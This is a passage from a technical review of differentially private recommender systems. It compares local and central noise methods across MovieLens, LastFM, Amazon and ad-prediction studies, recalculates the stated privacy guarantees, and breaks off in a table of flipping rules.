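In *Differentially Private Matrix Completion through Low-rank Matrix Factorization*, Wang, Zhao and Kolar (2023) reduce the number of ratings needed by a factor of about r⁴, where r is the number of hidden factors (625 when r is 5). They also drop the assumption that each training step uses a fresh sample of ratings. Their analysis still assumes that every cell is equally likely to be filled, which they acknowledge may not hold for real data.

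### What the bounds leave open

Whether a bound is useful in practice can depend on its constants. At an epsilon of 0.5, the limit of 4ε²n from Duchi and colleagues equals n, so it does not rule out learning as much from noisy reports as from true ones. But by direct calculation, for a film that half the users watched, 6,038 randomised responses at that epsilon give only about as much information as 360 true answers.

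The constants in matrix completion are larger. Chien and colleagues' theorem requires each user to have on the order of r⁶(ln n)³ ratings, even for an ideally well-behaved matrix. With five factors and 6,038 users, that is about 10 million ratings per user. The catalogue has only 3,258 films, so the theorem does not cover this dataset, although the formula for n still shows how the requirement changes with the size of the data.

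Lower bounds describe the hardest data that fit their assumptions, and real data may be easier. If a few hidden factors explain most viewing, for example, a model does not have to estimate 3,258 unrelated averages. Guarantees that a method will succeed can be too optimistic. Chien and colleagues found that the top 20% of films in MovieLens 10M receive more than 85% of the ratings, so a method that works when ratings are spread evenly may do badly on the other 80% of films. The bounds also apply to squared error or training loss, which don't determine Recall@10 or NDCG.

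The theory is least informative at large epsilons, which many experiments use. Above an epsilon of 1, Duchi and colleagues replace ε with e^ε − 1 in their lower bounds and with 1 − e^(−ε) in their upper bounds. For squared error, this widens the gap between the bounds by a factor of e^(2ε), which is about 7 at an epsilon of 1 and about 22,000 at 5.

In the film count example, the local error is 55 times the central error at an epsilon of 0.1 and 23 times at an epsilon of 5. At an epsilon of 5, the local error is 6.4 viewers, which is less than the variation of about 16 viewers that would come from drawing a different 6,038 people from the same population. LDP therefore loses little accuracy when counting the viewers of an average film at an epsilon of 5 per film, although its guarantee for a whole profile is extremely weak.

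## Experiments that add noise on the user's side

According to the counting formulas, flipping each item's bit should reduce accuracy only slightly at an epsilon of 5 and greatly at 0.1. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2024) trained three complete recommenders at seven epsilons from 0.01 to 5: ENMF, a neural form of matrix factorisation that learns from every empty cell instead of a sample of them; LightGCN, the graph model mentioned earlier; and MultVAE, a variational autoencoder.

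Müllner and colleagues used data from MovieLens 1M, the music service LastFM and Amazon's grocery reviews. They dropped scores below the average, which left a typical user with 95 films, 116 artists or 22 groceries. They trained on 60% of each user's interactions, tuned on 20% and tested on the last 20%, adding noise only to the training data.

### Recall, changed lists and popularity

At an epsilon of 0.1, Recall@10 fell by at least 37% on MovieLens, 48% on LastFM and 57% on Amazon for every model tested. The Amazon results were already worse than the baseline at an epsilon of 5, possibly because the profiles are so short. On MovieLens, ENMF and MultVAE scored slightly higher with a little noise than with none, and lost accuracy only below an epsilon of 3.

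Two choices by Müllner and colleagues may exaggerate these losses. They picked each model's settings on noise-free data and kept them for the noisy runs, where other settings might have worked better. They also define the loss as the average of each user's relative change in recall, which is undefined for users whose recall was zero without noise. Most users in the Amazon data probably fall into this group, since one model's average recall there was 0.08. If the average excludes them, it leaves out users whose recall could rise but not fall.

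Even at an epsilon of 5, at least 97% of users got a different item in their top ten, and at 0.1 about seven to nine of the ten items differed on average. But much of the change at large epsilons may not come from the privacy noise. At an epsilon of 5, the flips remove about 0.4 items from the average MovieLens training profile and add about 0.4 false ones, yet roughly three or four of the ten recommendations changed. Training the same model twice from different random starting points can also change its lists, and the paper doesn't compare two noise-free runs.

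The shift towards popular items is more convincing because it grows as epsilon shrinks. At an epsilon of 0.1, the average popularity of the recommended items rose by at least 20% on MovieLens, 47% on LastFM and 133% on Amazon. A rough calculation for MovieLens suggests that this happens because the noise distorts the data most for unpopular films. The false interactions are spread at random, about 46 per film. A film with 1,000 viewers in the training data keeps about 525 of them, far more than its false viewers. A film with ten viewers keeps about five, so it has about nine times as many false viewers as real ones.

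The noise harmed users with unusual tastes most. Müllner and colleagues compared the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular items in their profiles with the fifth who had the largest share. Without noise, LightGCN on MovieLens recommended films that were 42% more popular than those in the first group's own profiles and 53% more popular than those in the second group's. At an epsilon of 1, these figures rose to 116% and 73%. MultVAE on LastFM was an exception, since it recommended many obscure artists and served listeners with unusual tastes better than the others in this respect.

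### What the sampled non-interactions do to epsilon

To save computation in these experiments, Müllner and colleagues draw one random non-interaction for each interaction instead of using the whole catalogue. Only the drawn non-interactions can turn into false positives, which makes the guarantee much weaker than the stated epsilon.

Suppose a training profile has k interactions in a catalogue of m items, and p and q are the usual probabilities of keeping and flipping a bit. The noisy profile contains each true interaction with probability p. If every bit could flip, it would contain each untouched item with probability q. Under the shortcut, an untouched item must first be among the k that the sampling draws from m − k, so the probability falls to q × k/(m − k). For an item that appears in the noisy profile,

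> P[appears | interaction] / P[appears | no interaction] = (p/q) × (m − k)/k = e^ε × (m − k)/k
>
> effective epsilon ≈ ε + ln((m − k)/k)

On MovieLens, k is about 57 and m is 3,533, so the shortcut adds 4.1 to every stated epsilon, and a stated 0.1 becomes 4.2. This calculation uses only the training part of the profile because the noise covers only that part. Using the full profile of 95 films would give 3.7.

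| Dataset | Items | Interactions in a training profile | Stated 0.1 becomes | Stated 1 becomes | Stated 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 3,533 | 57 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| LastFM | 78,799 | 70 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Amazon Grocery | 6,839 | 13 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

These values were calculated from the published procedure and average profile sizes; Müllner and colleagues do not report them. In their slides, they describe the noise slightly differently, as replacing an interaction, with probability q, by a random non-interaction, but the odds for each item are the same. The formula holds for a typical noisy profile. Unusually long profiles reveal more, because a user with k interactions can never report more than 2k items, but they are so rare that a tiny delta would account for them.

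The share of real films in a noisy profile gives a quick check on the stated epsilon. At a stated epsilon of 0.1, the user watched about 52% of the films in the noisy profile. An observer who sees a film there can raise their estimate that the user watched it from the base rate of 1.6% to 52%, which multiplies the odds by 67, or e^4.2. If every bit could flip, only 1.8% of the reported films would be real. Even at a stated epsilon of zero, which should reveal nothing, half of the films in the noisy profile would be real.

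The shortcut also changes what the accuracy results mean. Flipping the whole catalogue at a genuine epsilon of 4.2 would produce the same share of real films but keep 56 of the 57 true interactions, while the shortcut keeps 30. The 37% loss on MovieLens therefore probably overstates the loss at an epsilon of 4.2. At a genuine epsilon of 0.1, the same 30 films would be mixed with about 1,650 false ones, so the loss would very likely exceed 37%.

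Müllner and colleagues took the shortcut from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), who report that PriRec, their system for recommending places to visit, has accuracy comparable to or better than that of factorisation machines, a standard model. That result needs the same check before anyone uses it as evidence that a small epsilon reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Item similarities from flipped histories

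Gao and colleagues do apply random flipping to the whole catalogue in DPLCF, the system described earlier in which the server estimates item similarities and the device ranks. On MovieLens, at an epsilon of 1 per interaction, the relative loss is 18% in HR@10 (the hit ratio, or the share of users whose hidden film reached the top ten) and 14% in NDCG@10.

The server's correction for the flips helps mainly at the top of the list. It raised HR@2 from 37% to 42%, compared with 47% without noise, but raised HR@10 by only two points. The correction also helps less when each film has more neighbours. It improved NDCG@5 by 12% with 20 neighbours and by 5% with 50, presumably because adding up more similarities averages out some of the noise.

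The accuracy loss might be larger in a deployed system, because ranking each hidden film against only 99 others from a catalogue of 9,953 can mask the effect of noise. The dataset also favours LDP, since it has 74,529 users with about 253 interactions each.

On the phone data, which covers only 871 users, the best symmetric version reduced HR@10 by 37%, to 55%. An asymmetric version reduced it by 32%, to 59%. The asymmetric version reports every app the user has, and also reports each app the user doesn't have with probability e^(−ε), which is 37% at an epsilon of 1.

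That version does not satisfy differential privacy, so the 59% is not evidence of how much accuracy is lost at an epsilon of 1. Gao and colleagues check only the ratio for a reported 1, which is e^ε. A reported 0 is always true, so its ratio is infinite and no epsilon can bound it. Someone who knows ten uncommon apps on a person's phone can be sure of finding all ten in that person's report. A user with none of them would report all ten about once in 22,000 times, so among 871 users the match would almost certainly be unique.

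### Noise on gradients

A device can also keep its history and send noisy gradients. Shin, Kim and colleagues did this for star ratings in *Privacy Enhanced Matrix Factorization for Recommendation with Local Differential Privacy* (2018), aiming to hide both the ratings and the list of rated items. Minto, Haller and colleagues credit them with the first recommender to require LDP for everything a user contributes, in *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering With Implicit Feedback* (2021).

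The difficulty is the size of the gradient, which has one number for every entry in the item table. Shin and colleagues compress it with a random projection, and the server reconstructs the gradient from the noisy result. The reconstruction relies on most entries being zero. Most are zero for ratings, where only rated items have a gradient, but not for implicit feedback when the model also learns from the empty cells.

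Minto and colleagues sample the gradient instead. In each round of training, the server sends out the item embeddings, and the device computes a user embedding, which it keeps private, and a gradient for the item embeddings. It picks 100 entries of that gradient at random and clips each to between −1 and 1. For each entry, it sends the position and one noisy bit. At an epsilon of 2.5 per report, the bit is "high" 92% of the time for an entry of 1, half the time for an entry of 0 and 8% of the time for an entry of −1. The server averages the bits and rescales them to get an unbiased estimate.

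With five numbers per film, the full MovieLens table has about 49,000 entries, so each device reports on 0.2% of them in a round. Accuracy therefore depends on how many devices report on the same entry. The third column below shows the number of reports in a round divided by the number of entries, a ratio that Minto and colleagues do not calculate. Random guessing would give an HR@10 of 0.10.

| Users | Films | Reports per entry in each round | HR@10 |
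|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 9,781 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 50,000 | 9,781 | 102 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.63 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 0.68 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.70 |

The model learns almost nothing from 20 reports per entry and a lot from 200, whether the difference comes from more users or fewer films. This fits the theory, in which LDP needs more users as the catalogue grows.

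On the full dataset of 75,040 users, HR@10 was 0.51, which is 37% lower than the 0.82 for non-private matrix factorisation. HR@2 fell by half. Sending 250 reports per round instead of 100 raised HR@10 only to 0.54.

Minto and colleagues calculate the user-level epsilon by multiplying the number of reports by the epsilon of each, which gives 250 for 100 reports. But that covers only one of the 20 training rounds. Over all 20, a device sends 2,000 reports, for a total epsilon of 5,000 by simple composition. Tighter accounting would not lower this total much, because each report has so little noise that the average privacy loss for the worst pair of histories is already about 4,200. A proxy server removes network addresses and mixes the reports of different users, so the recommender cannot easily tell which reports came from the same user. This may protect users, but only if they can trust the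 proxy, and it does not reduce the local epsilon.

They also consider their guarantee much stronger than that of Gao and colleagues, and argue that an epsilon for gradients is hard to compare with one for histories. The two can be compared, however, because the device computes the gradient from the history, so any limit on what the reports reveal about the gradient also limits what they reveal about the history. In DPLCF with an epsilon of 1 per film, two average users with no films in common differ in 506 bits, for a total epsilon of 506. Two users who differed on every film would have a total of 9,953. The gradient method has a bound of 5,000 with 100 reports per round and 12,500 with 250. None of these values is low enough to protect a whole profile in any formal sense, and for typical users the gradient method has both a weaker bound and lower accuracy.

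### Noisy ratings and a result better than the baseline

*An improved matrix factorization with local differential privacy based on piecewise mechanism* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to hide the list of items a user has rated, which many schemes for star ratings leave exposed. *Private and Utility Enhanced Recommendations with Local Differential Privacy* (Neera, Chen and colleagues) adds Laplace noise within fixed limits on the user's device. This noise greatly reduces accuracy, so the server uses a statistical model, a mixture of bell curves, to recover some of it.

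Other studies measure intermediate steps rather than recommendation accuracy. Hillebrand and colleagues, whose 2025 method compresses flipped histories, tested how well the server could estimate the number of films that two users share. Their method needed a larger epsilon to match the accuracy of ordinary flipping. Rahali and colleagues measured how often the server put users in the right group, and report 90% success at an epsilon of 0.8 but 80% at 2. The lower epsilon adds more noise, which should not improve the grouping, so other settings probably differed between the two results.

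*DPSR* (Ali, 2025) reports that, surprisingly, the private method was more accurate than the non-private baseline at an epsilon of 1. Its RMSE was 0.982, 10.56% lower than the baseline's 1.098. DPSR adds Laplace noise to every rating, blends each noisy rating with the same user's ratings of similar items, and then fits a matrix with only a few hidden factors. The last two steps use only noisy ratings, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

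In DPSR, a trusted operator holds the true ratings and adds noise before releasing them, so the noise is not local. Not every paper uses "local" this way. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) uses it for noise that a trusted cloud adds to records of drivers' behaviour. DPSR's guarantee covers the value of one rating but does not hide which items were rated.

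DPSR's privacy guarantee is also flawed at small epsilons, because the amount of noise depends on the rating it is meant to hide. Extreme ratings get less noise than middling ones. If the average rating is 3 and the stated epsilon is 0.1, a true 5 is 1.35 times as likely as a true 3 to produce a noisy rating just below 5. A ratio that large requires an epsilon of at least 0.3. At an epsilon of 1, this particular leak stays within the bound.

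The improvement has more to do with the baseline, which made poor use of its training data, than with the noise. Ali used artificial data with 300 users, 200 items and 6,000 ratings, of which 4,800 were for training. The matrix factorisation model has 4,000 parameters, so it had only 1.2 training ratings per parameter. Plain Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1 also beat the baseline, with an RMSE of 1.057, although that noise has a standard deviation of 57 stars on a five-star scale. DPSR's RMSE rose as the noise decreased, from 0.978 at an epsilon of 0.5 to 1.075 at 10.

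The baseline's average absolute error supports the same conclusion. If the errors formed a bell curve around zero, it would be about 80% of the RMSE. Here it is 1.019, or 93%, so most errors were close to one star in size. A model that misjudged the average rating by about a star would produce this pattern. The lower RMSE also did not lead to better rankings, since NDCG@10 was 0.031 for DPSR at an epsilon of 1 and 0.033 for the baseline. A fair test would apply the same smoothing to the true ratings, but Ali does not include one.

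### Which results can be compared

The table lists the accuracy each method lost relative to its own non-private baseline. If the stated epsilon does not describe a method's full guarantee, the fourth column uses the calculations above.

| Study and data | Privacy unit | Stated epsilon | Epsilon after checking | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müllner and colleagues, MovieLens 1M | One interaction | 0.1 | About 4.2 | At least 37% of Recall@10 |
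| Müllner and colleagues, LastFM | One interaction | 0.1 | About 7.1 | At least 48% of Recall@10 |
| Müllner and colleagues, Amazon Grocery | One interaction | 0.1 | About 6.3 | At least 57% of Recall@10 |
| Gao and colleagues, MovieLens 20M, symmetric | One interaction | 1 | 1 | 18% of HR@10 |
| Gao and colleagues, phone apps, symmetric | One interaction | 1 | 1 | 37% of HR@10 |
| Gao and colleagues, phone apps, asymmetric | One interaction | 1 | No finite value | 32% of HR@10 |
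| Minto and colleagues, MovieLens 20M | Everything a user contributed | 250 | 5,000 | 37% of HR@10 |
| Ali, artificial ratings | Value of one rating | 1 | 1, with a trusted operator | None, against a weak baseline |

The two MovieLens 20M rows are the closest match. Both studies kept only users and films with at least 60 interactions, hid each user's latest film and ranked it against 99 others, so their accuracy figures are comparable, although they use privacy units that are not. The two symmetric rows from Gao and colleagues use the same method and an actual epsilon of 1, and differ mainly in the data. The MovieLens set has 86 times as many users and lost half as much accuracy. The three rows from Müllner and colleagues use the same procedure at different levels of protection, so they cannot show which dataset loses the least accuracy to noise. Their Recall@10 comes from ranking the full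 catalogue, so comparing it with an HR@10 from ranking 100 items would make DPLCF look better than it is.

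## Experiments that add noise during central training

The local method in the previous section that covered everything a user contributed had a total epsilon of 5,000. A trusted operator can protect whole users with an epsilon between 1 and 20 and still make useful recommendations. The best evidence for this comes from a series of studies on two MovieLens benchmarks. In the first, models predict star ratings on MovieLens 10M and are scored by RMSE. In the second, models rank the whole MovieLens 20M catalogue to predict which films a user rated four stars or more, and are scored by Recall@20. All epsilons for these two benchmarks are user-level, with a delta of about 10⁻⁵.

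### Private alternating least squares

Alternating least squares trains a matrix factorisation model without gradient steps. If the item embeddings are fixed, the best embedding for each user is the solution to a small system of linear equations. The same is true for each item if the user embeddings are fixed, so training alternates between the two. For film i, the solution is

> q_i = (A_i + λI)⁻¹ b_i, where A_i = Σ p_u p_uᵀ and b_i = Σ r_ui p_u

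The sums cover the users who rated the film, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the embeddings small. With 32 numbers per embedding, A_i is a 32 × 32 matrix and b_i is a list of 32 numbers. The film's embedding depends on private data only through these two sums, so Chien and colleagues add the noise there:

1. Keep at most k ratings from each user for training the item embeddings.
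2. Start with random item embeddings.
3. Compute each user's embedding from the user's ratings and the current item embeddings, without noise, and shorten it to a length of at most 1.
4. Compute A_i and b_i for every film, and add Gaussian noise to both.
5. Replace any negative eigenvalues of the noisy A_i with zero, then solve for the film's embedding.
6. Return to step 3 until the planned number of rounds is complete.

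The true A_i never has negative eigenvalues, but the noise can create them. When Chien and colleagues left out the correction in step 5, the model performed terribly.

Private alternating least squares needs few noisy rounds because each round computes the best item embeddings for the current user embeddings, whereas a gradient step only moves slightly towards them. The researchers ran 15 rounds without privacy, but their best private models used between one and three. For a fixed epsilon, the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so running two rounds instead of 15 makes the noise 2.7 times smaller. DP-SGD typically takes thousands of steps. It gains some privacy from random batches, which alternating least squares does not because it uses every user in every round, but in these experiments the shorter training helped more.

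| Epsilon | RMSE, MovieLens 10M | Increase | Recall@20, MovieLens 20M | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.785 | – | 0.360 | – |
| 20 | 0.837 | 6.7% | 0.344 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.853 | 8.7% | 0.337 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.873 | 11.1% | 0.333 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.940 | 19.7% | 0.312 | 13.3% |

The private figures are averages over 20 runs. The non-private recall of 0.360 is an earlier published result for alternating least squares, and an elaborate autoencoder had reached 0.414 on the same benchmark. The private models' recall is 17% to 25% lower than the autoencoder's, but part of that gap comes from the simpler model rather than from privacy.

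The stated epsilons are correct for the final training run. Recalculating them from the published noise levels for MovieLens 10M gives 1.00, 5.01, 10.04 and 19.8. The stated epsilons do not cover privacy loss from the hyperparameter search, which Chien and colleagues deliberately excluded.

### The cost of limiting each user's contribution

Some of the accuracy loss comes from limiting the number of ratings per user rather than from adding noise. When Chien and colleagues trained a model without noise on at most 50 ratings per user, RMSE rose from 0.785 to 0.812. The private model with the same limit and an epsilon of 10 had an RMSE of 0.854, so the limit alone accounts for roughly two fifths of the increase.

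Removing the limit would not recover that accuracy, because the noise has to be large enough to hide the contribution of the user who affects the most films. If a user with 2,000 ratings could contribute all of them, the noise would have to be 6.3 times as large as with a limit of 50.

The operator's choice of which ratings to keep also affects accuracy. Random selection increases popular films' share of the data, because users with few ratings tend to rate popular films and the limit gives these users more weight. Chien and colleagues instead kept each user's ratings of the least popular films, judging popularity from noisy counts. At an epsilon of 10, this lowered RMSE from 0.870 to 0.854. It made little difference to models trained without noise.

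Rare films still do badly. In the MovieLens 20M run with an epsilon of 1, the noise in b_i has a typical length of 64 × √32, or 362, while each viewer adds at most 1 to the signal. A film therefore needs at least 362 retained ratings for its signal to match the noise, or about 79 at an epsilon of 10.

The researchers dealt with this by training embeddings only for the most popular films. On MovieLens 20M, the best models covered 5% of the catalogue, about 1,000 of 20,108 films, except at an epsilon of 5, where the best model covered 10%. Recall@20 can stay high because most of the hidden ratings are for popular films. A service meant to recommend obscure films would lose much more accuracy than the table shows.

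### Public information about the films

An operator can improve the embeddings of rare films with information that needs no protection, such as the cast. Curmei, Krichene and colleagues (2023), in *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features*, built on private alternating least squares by factorising two matrices at once. One contains the users' ratings and the other contains the films' public features, and both share the same film embeddings. In effect, a feature such as "directed by James Cameron" becomes an extra user who likes all of Cameron's films. The item step becomes

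> q_i = (noisy A_i + α·A′_i)⁻¹ × (noisy b_i + α·b′_i)

where A′_i and b′_i come from the public features and contain no noise. A larger α makes the embedding less sensitive to noise but ties it more closely to the features.

On MovieLens 10M, public data closed up to 60% of the gap in RMSE between the private and non-private models. The gap was widest at small epsilons. Curmei and colleagues tested three kinds of public data: genres, topics and cast lists from Wikidata; similarity scores between films; and ratings from users they treated as public. The public ratings helped most overall, and ratings from just 1,000 such users worked about as well as the best Wikidata features. But Wikidata helped most for less popular films. The most popular quarter of films accounted for 37% of the Wikidata entries, compared with 90% of the public ratings.

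The similarity scores may not be public. Curmei and colleagues computed them with a non-private model trained on MovieLens 20M, which shares users with MovieLens 10M. They removed the shared users from the public ratings but don't say they did the same for the similarity scores. If the shared users stayed in, the scores could reveal information about the people the experiment is meant to protect, and the stated epsilon would not cover that leak. The Wikidata results avoid this problem and are closer to what a real service could do.

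### DP-SGD compared with noisy summaries

The sums A_i and b_i contain everything that the squared error needs to know about film i from the private data. Statisticians call such summaries sufficient statistics, and adding noise to them is sufficient-statistics perturbation. Krichene and colleagues extended the idea to a small neural network, the item encoder, which computes a film's embedding from its public features. The gradient for the encoder's parameters is

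> Σ J_i (A_i q_i − b_i), over all films

J_i describes how the film's embedding changes with the parameters, and it depends only on public features. In a test with 16 steps, adding noise to A_i and b_i once and reusing the noisy values gave better accuracy than adding fresh noise at every step.

Krichene and colleagues compared this method with DP-SGD by changing only the item update, which uses noisy summaries in one version and DP-SGD in the other. Both versions compute user embeddings exactly as private alternating least squares does. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each version.

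On MovieLens 20M, DP-SGD did clearly worse than training with noisy summaries for epsilons from 1 to 20. Adding film features improved the model trained with noisy summaries but made the DP-SGD model worse than one that used only film identities. This is probably because the features add parameters, and DP-SGD must add noise to each one. The benchmark has 25,805 features but only 2,010 films in training, so a table with one row per feature is about 13 times as large as a table with one row per film, and the norm of DP-SGD's noise vector is about 3.6 times as large. Noise on the summaries depends on the number of films and the embedding size, not on the number of features.

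The two methods were closer on MovieLens 10M, where DP-SGD with film features had a lower RMSE than private alternating least squares without them. This dataset has only 5.5 features per film, so the theory predicts a smaller advantage for the summaries. DP-SGD also seemed to do better than the summaries on less popular films, so the summaries' overall lead comes from popular ones.

Training with DP-SGD took about 100 times as long as training from the summaries on MovieLens 10M, and nearly 1,000 times as long on MovieLens 20M. Once the server has the summaries, each pass processes every film once, whereas DP-SGD processes a film again for every batch that includes it.

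Krichene and colleagues also tested plain DP-SGD, which trains all the parameters together instead of alternating between users and items. On MovieLens 20M, its Recall@20 was 0.206 at an epsilon of 20, lower than every other method scored at an epsilon of 1. Private alternating least squares reached 0.344 at an epsilon of 20, compared with the non-private 0.360. It therefore recovered about 90% of the recall that plain DP-SGD lost, without weakening the user-level guarantee. Measured against the autoencoder's 0.414, it recovered about two thirds.

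This estimate covers one dataset and compares two whole training procedures, not just two ways of adding noise. It still shows that a poor result with DP-SGD is weak evidence that central privacy must greatly reduce accuracy. An operator cannot always switch methods, because the summaries stay valid throughout training only when the model uses squared error and combines user and item embeddings with a dot product. Krichene and colleagues describe a version for other convex losses that must recompute the summaries, but they did not test it.

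On MovieLens 10M, their noisy summaries with film features gave an RMSE 0.025 lower than the method of Curmei and colleagues at an epsilon of 1, and 0.012 lower at an epsilon of 20. Researchers consider an improvement of 0.004 significant on this benchmark. The best private methods therefore now lose less accuracy than the table above shows, at least when public features are available.

### A private autoencoder

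Autoencoders have no such summaries, so researchers usually train private versions with some form of DP-SGD. *Differentially private recommender system with variational autoencoders* (Fang, Du and Wu, 2022) reports surprisingly small accuracy losses even with few users. The table shows its results on MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users. Each user picks a random epsilon up to the stated maximum.

| Maximum epsilon | NDCG@100 | Loss | Recall@20 | Loss |
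|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.44 | – | 0.62 | – |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 5% | 0.55 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 7% | 0.53 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 14% | 0.49 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 36% | 0.20 | 68% |

With a maximum epsilon of 1, the private model scored about 12% lower on NDCG@100 and 13% lower on Recall@20 than the non-private model on MovieLens 20M. On Netflix data with about 279,000 users, the two models scored the same to two decimal places.

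Fang and colleagues call their guarantee user-level, but they define neighbouring datasets as differing in only one sample from one user. Their epsilons are therefore not comparable with those for private alternating least squares. The clipping norm in their method is also set from the exact gradients, which depend on private data, but the privacy proof assumes the norm is fixed in advance.

The small losses are also hard to reconcile with the published noise formula, which is based on the assumption that one sample can change a user's average gradient by the full clipping norm. The MovieLens 100K model has 275,802 parameters and uses ten users per batch. If all ten users have an epsilon of 1 and the same clipping norm, the noise in the batch average would be about 800 times as long as the longest possible clipped gradient. A model could hardly learn from such updates, so the experiments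 probably used less noise than the formula gives. Until someone reproduces them with a checked privacy accountant, they are weak evidence about how much accuracy a private autoencoder loses.

### Ad prediction

Predicting whether someone will click on an ad is similar to predicting whether they will choose a film, but the datasets are much larger and clicks are rare. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022), Denison, Ghazi and colleagues trained neural networks for three tasks at Google. One was to predict clicks in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. The other two were to predict, from Google's own data, whether a click leads to a conversion, such as a purchase, and how many conversions follow. The table shows how much higher each model's loss was than that of the same model trained without privacy.

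| Epsilon | Clicks | Any conversion | Number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 10.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 60.6% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 41.2% |

The first two columns show the increase in 1 − AUC. For clicks, AUC falls from 0.806 without privacy to 0.774 at an epsilon of 0.5, a drop of 4%. The model loses about 10% of its advantage over guessing, which may be a more informative measure because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column uses Poisson log loss, which has no natural zero, so its percentages can't be compared with the others, but they show that predicting counts remained difficult even at an epsilon of 50.

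The loss for clicks hardly changes between epsilons of 10 and 50, even though the noise becomes much smaller. Clipping and the changes to training therefore probably cause much of the remaining loss.

These epsilons protect a single labelled example, such as one ad shown to one person. For someone with 20 examples in the data, the conversion rule described earlier turns an epsilon of 0.5 into 10. Denison and colleagues set delta to one divided by the total number of examples, and the rule raises it to about 0.01. Their result at an epsilon of 0.5 therefore gives little indication of how much accuracy would be lost by protecting whole users.

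Reusing the best settings from non-private training gave much worse results than tuning them again for DP-SGD. With an epsilon of 0.5, a clipping norm of 30 and batches of 1,024, the click model did no better than guessing. With batches of 16,384 and eight times as many passes through the data, its AUC rose to 0.774. The best reported AUC with batches of 1,024 was 0.750, using a lower clipping norm. Denison and colleagues did not include the privacy loss from tuning in epsilon either.

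Such large batches are practical only with the two-pass method described earlier. On one graphics processor, that method handled batches of 524,288, while the straightforward version of DP-SGD ran out of memory with a batch of 64. At a batch size of 1,024, the two-pass method ran at 14.07 steps per second, compared with 14.17 for training without privacy.

Later work on ads often reduces what needs protection. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) covers the case where only some features are sensitive, and reports better results than natural baselines on real ad data. *RPWithPrior* (2026) protects only the label, which in its Criteo experiment is the amount a customer spent. Label privacy does not hide which product a person clicked on, so the paper's results cannot replace the DP-SGD figures. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025) released a large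 bidding dataset that researchers could use to retest private ad models on more recent data.

### Large embedding tables

The row selection by Ghazi and colleagues, described earlier, lowered AUC by less than 0.005 compared with ordinary DP-SGD. This loss is in addition to any loss from DP-SGD itself. The privacy unit is again one training example.

Their analysis of convex training explains when leaving out rows should improve accuracy. Let D be the number of parameters, h the number that still receive updates, γ the share of the gradient that the selection discards, L the largest gradient length, σ the standard deviation of the noise per parameter, and T the number of steps. The selective method has a better error bound than DP-SGD if

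> √(L²(1 + γ)² + hσ²) + γL√T < √(L² + Dσ²)

Suppose L is 1, a million parameters each receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and training takes 10,000 steps. The right side is then 10.05. If the selection keeps 10,000 parameters and discards 5% of the gradient, the left side is 6.45, so selection helps. If it discards 10%, the left side is 11.49, so ordinary DP-SGD has the better bound.

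The discarded share matters more in longer training because the resulting bias has the same direction at every step, while the noise partly cancels out. Chien and colleagues also accepted some bias to reduce noise on MovieLens 10M, where the best model at an epsilon of 1 covered only 5% of the films but more than half of the ratings.

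## Experiments that test both on the same data

The studies described so far tested local and central noise separately, with different data, models and ways of ranking. Up to late 2026, only Parsarad and Wagner appear to have trained the same recommenders with both LDP and DP-SGD. They used BPR, NCF, a VAE, and a matrix factorisation trained on squared error, which they call SVD. They trained each model at ten noise levels on 80% of each user's interactions in the filtered MovieLens 1M and Yelp data, and measured accuracy with NDCG@10.

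### What the two methods scored

NCF with DP-SGD did best. At an epsilon near 1, its NDCG was less than 10% below the non-private baseline, and on MovieLens it scored about 0.6 even at an epsilon of 0.1. BPR with DP-SGD scored about 0.4 on both datasets for epsilons between 1 and 10. DP-SGD beat LDP in three of the eight combinations of model and dataset, namely NCF on both datasets and BPR on MovieLens. LDP did better for SVD on both datasets, BPR on Yelp and the VAE on MovieLens. The VAE did badly on Yelp even without noise.

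Parsarad and Wagner nevertheless recommend DP-SGD when accuracy matters most and epsilon is at least 1. They argue that DP-SGD preserves patterns shared by many users, while LDP distorts each user's signal before the server combines it with others. They find that LDP is more accurate at very small epsilons.

NCF had six runs per setting, but SVD and BPR had only three on MovieLens and two on Yelp. With two runs, a 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the average by more than six times the difference between the runs. LDP's two wins on Yelp could therefore be due to chance unless the margins were large.

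The scores also look high for a ranking of the full catalogue. The average MovieLens user has about 14 test films, and an NDCG@10 of 0.6 would require about six of these in the top ten. When Müllner and colleagues ranked the full MovieLens catalogue, one of their models placed only about three of the average user's 19 test films in the top ten, a Recall@10 of 0.17. Parsarad and Wagner do not say whether they ranked the test films against a random sample of films. If they did, their results probably understate the effect of noise.

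### Which interactions the local method flips

LDP's accuracy changed surprisingly little with epsilon, probably because the local method protected users less than the stated epsilons imply. The published formulas are those of ordinary randomised response, but Parsarad and Wagner also write that they perturb only positive feedback, because missing interactions reveal less. They took the method from Müllner and colleagues, who flip interactions and an equal number of randomly sampled non-interactions.

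The description therefore fits three rules. The table shows what each would do to an average training profile at a stated epsilon of 0.1. The average profile has about 111 films on MovieLens and 14 businesses on Yelp.

| Rule | MovieLens: true and false films | Yelp: true and false businesses | Actual epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip interactions only | 58 and 0 | 7 and 0 | No finite value |
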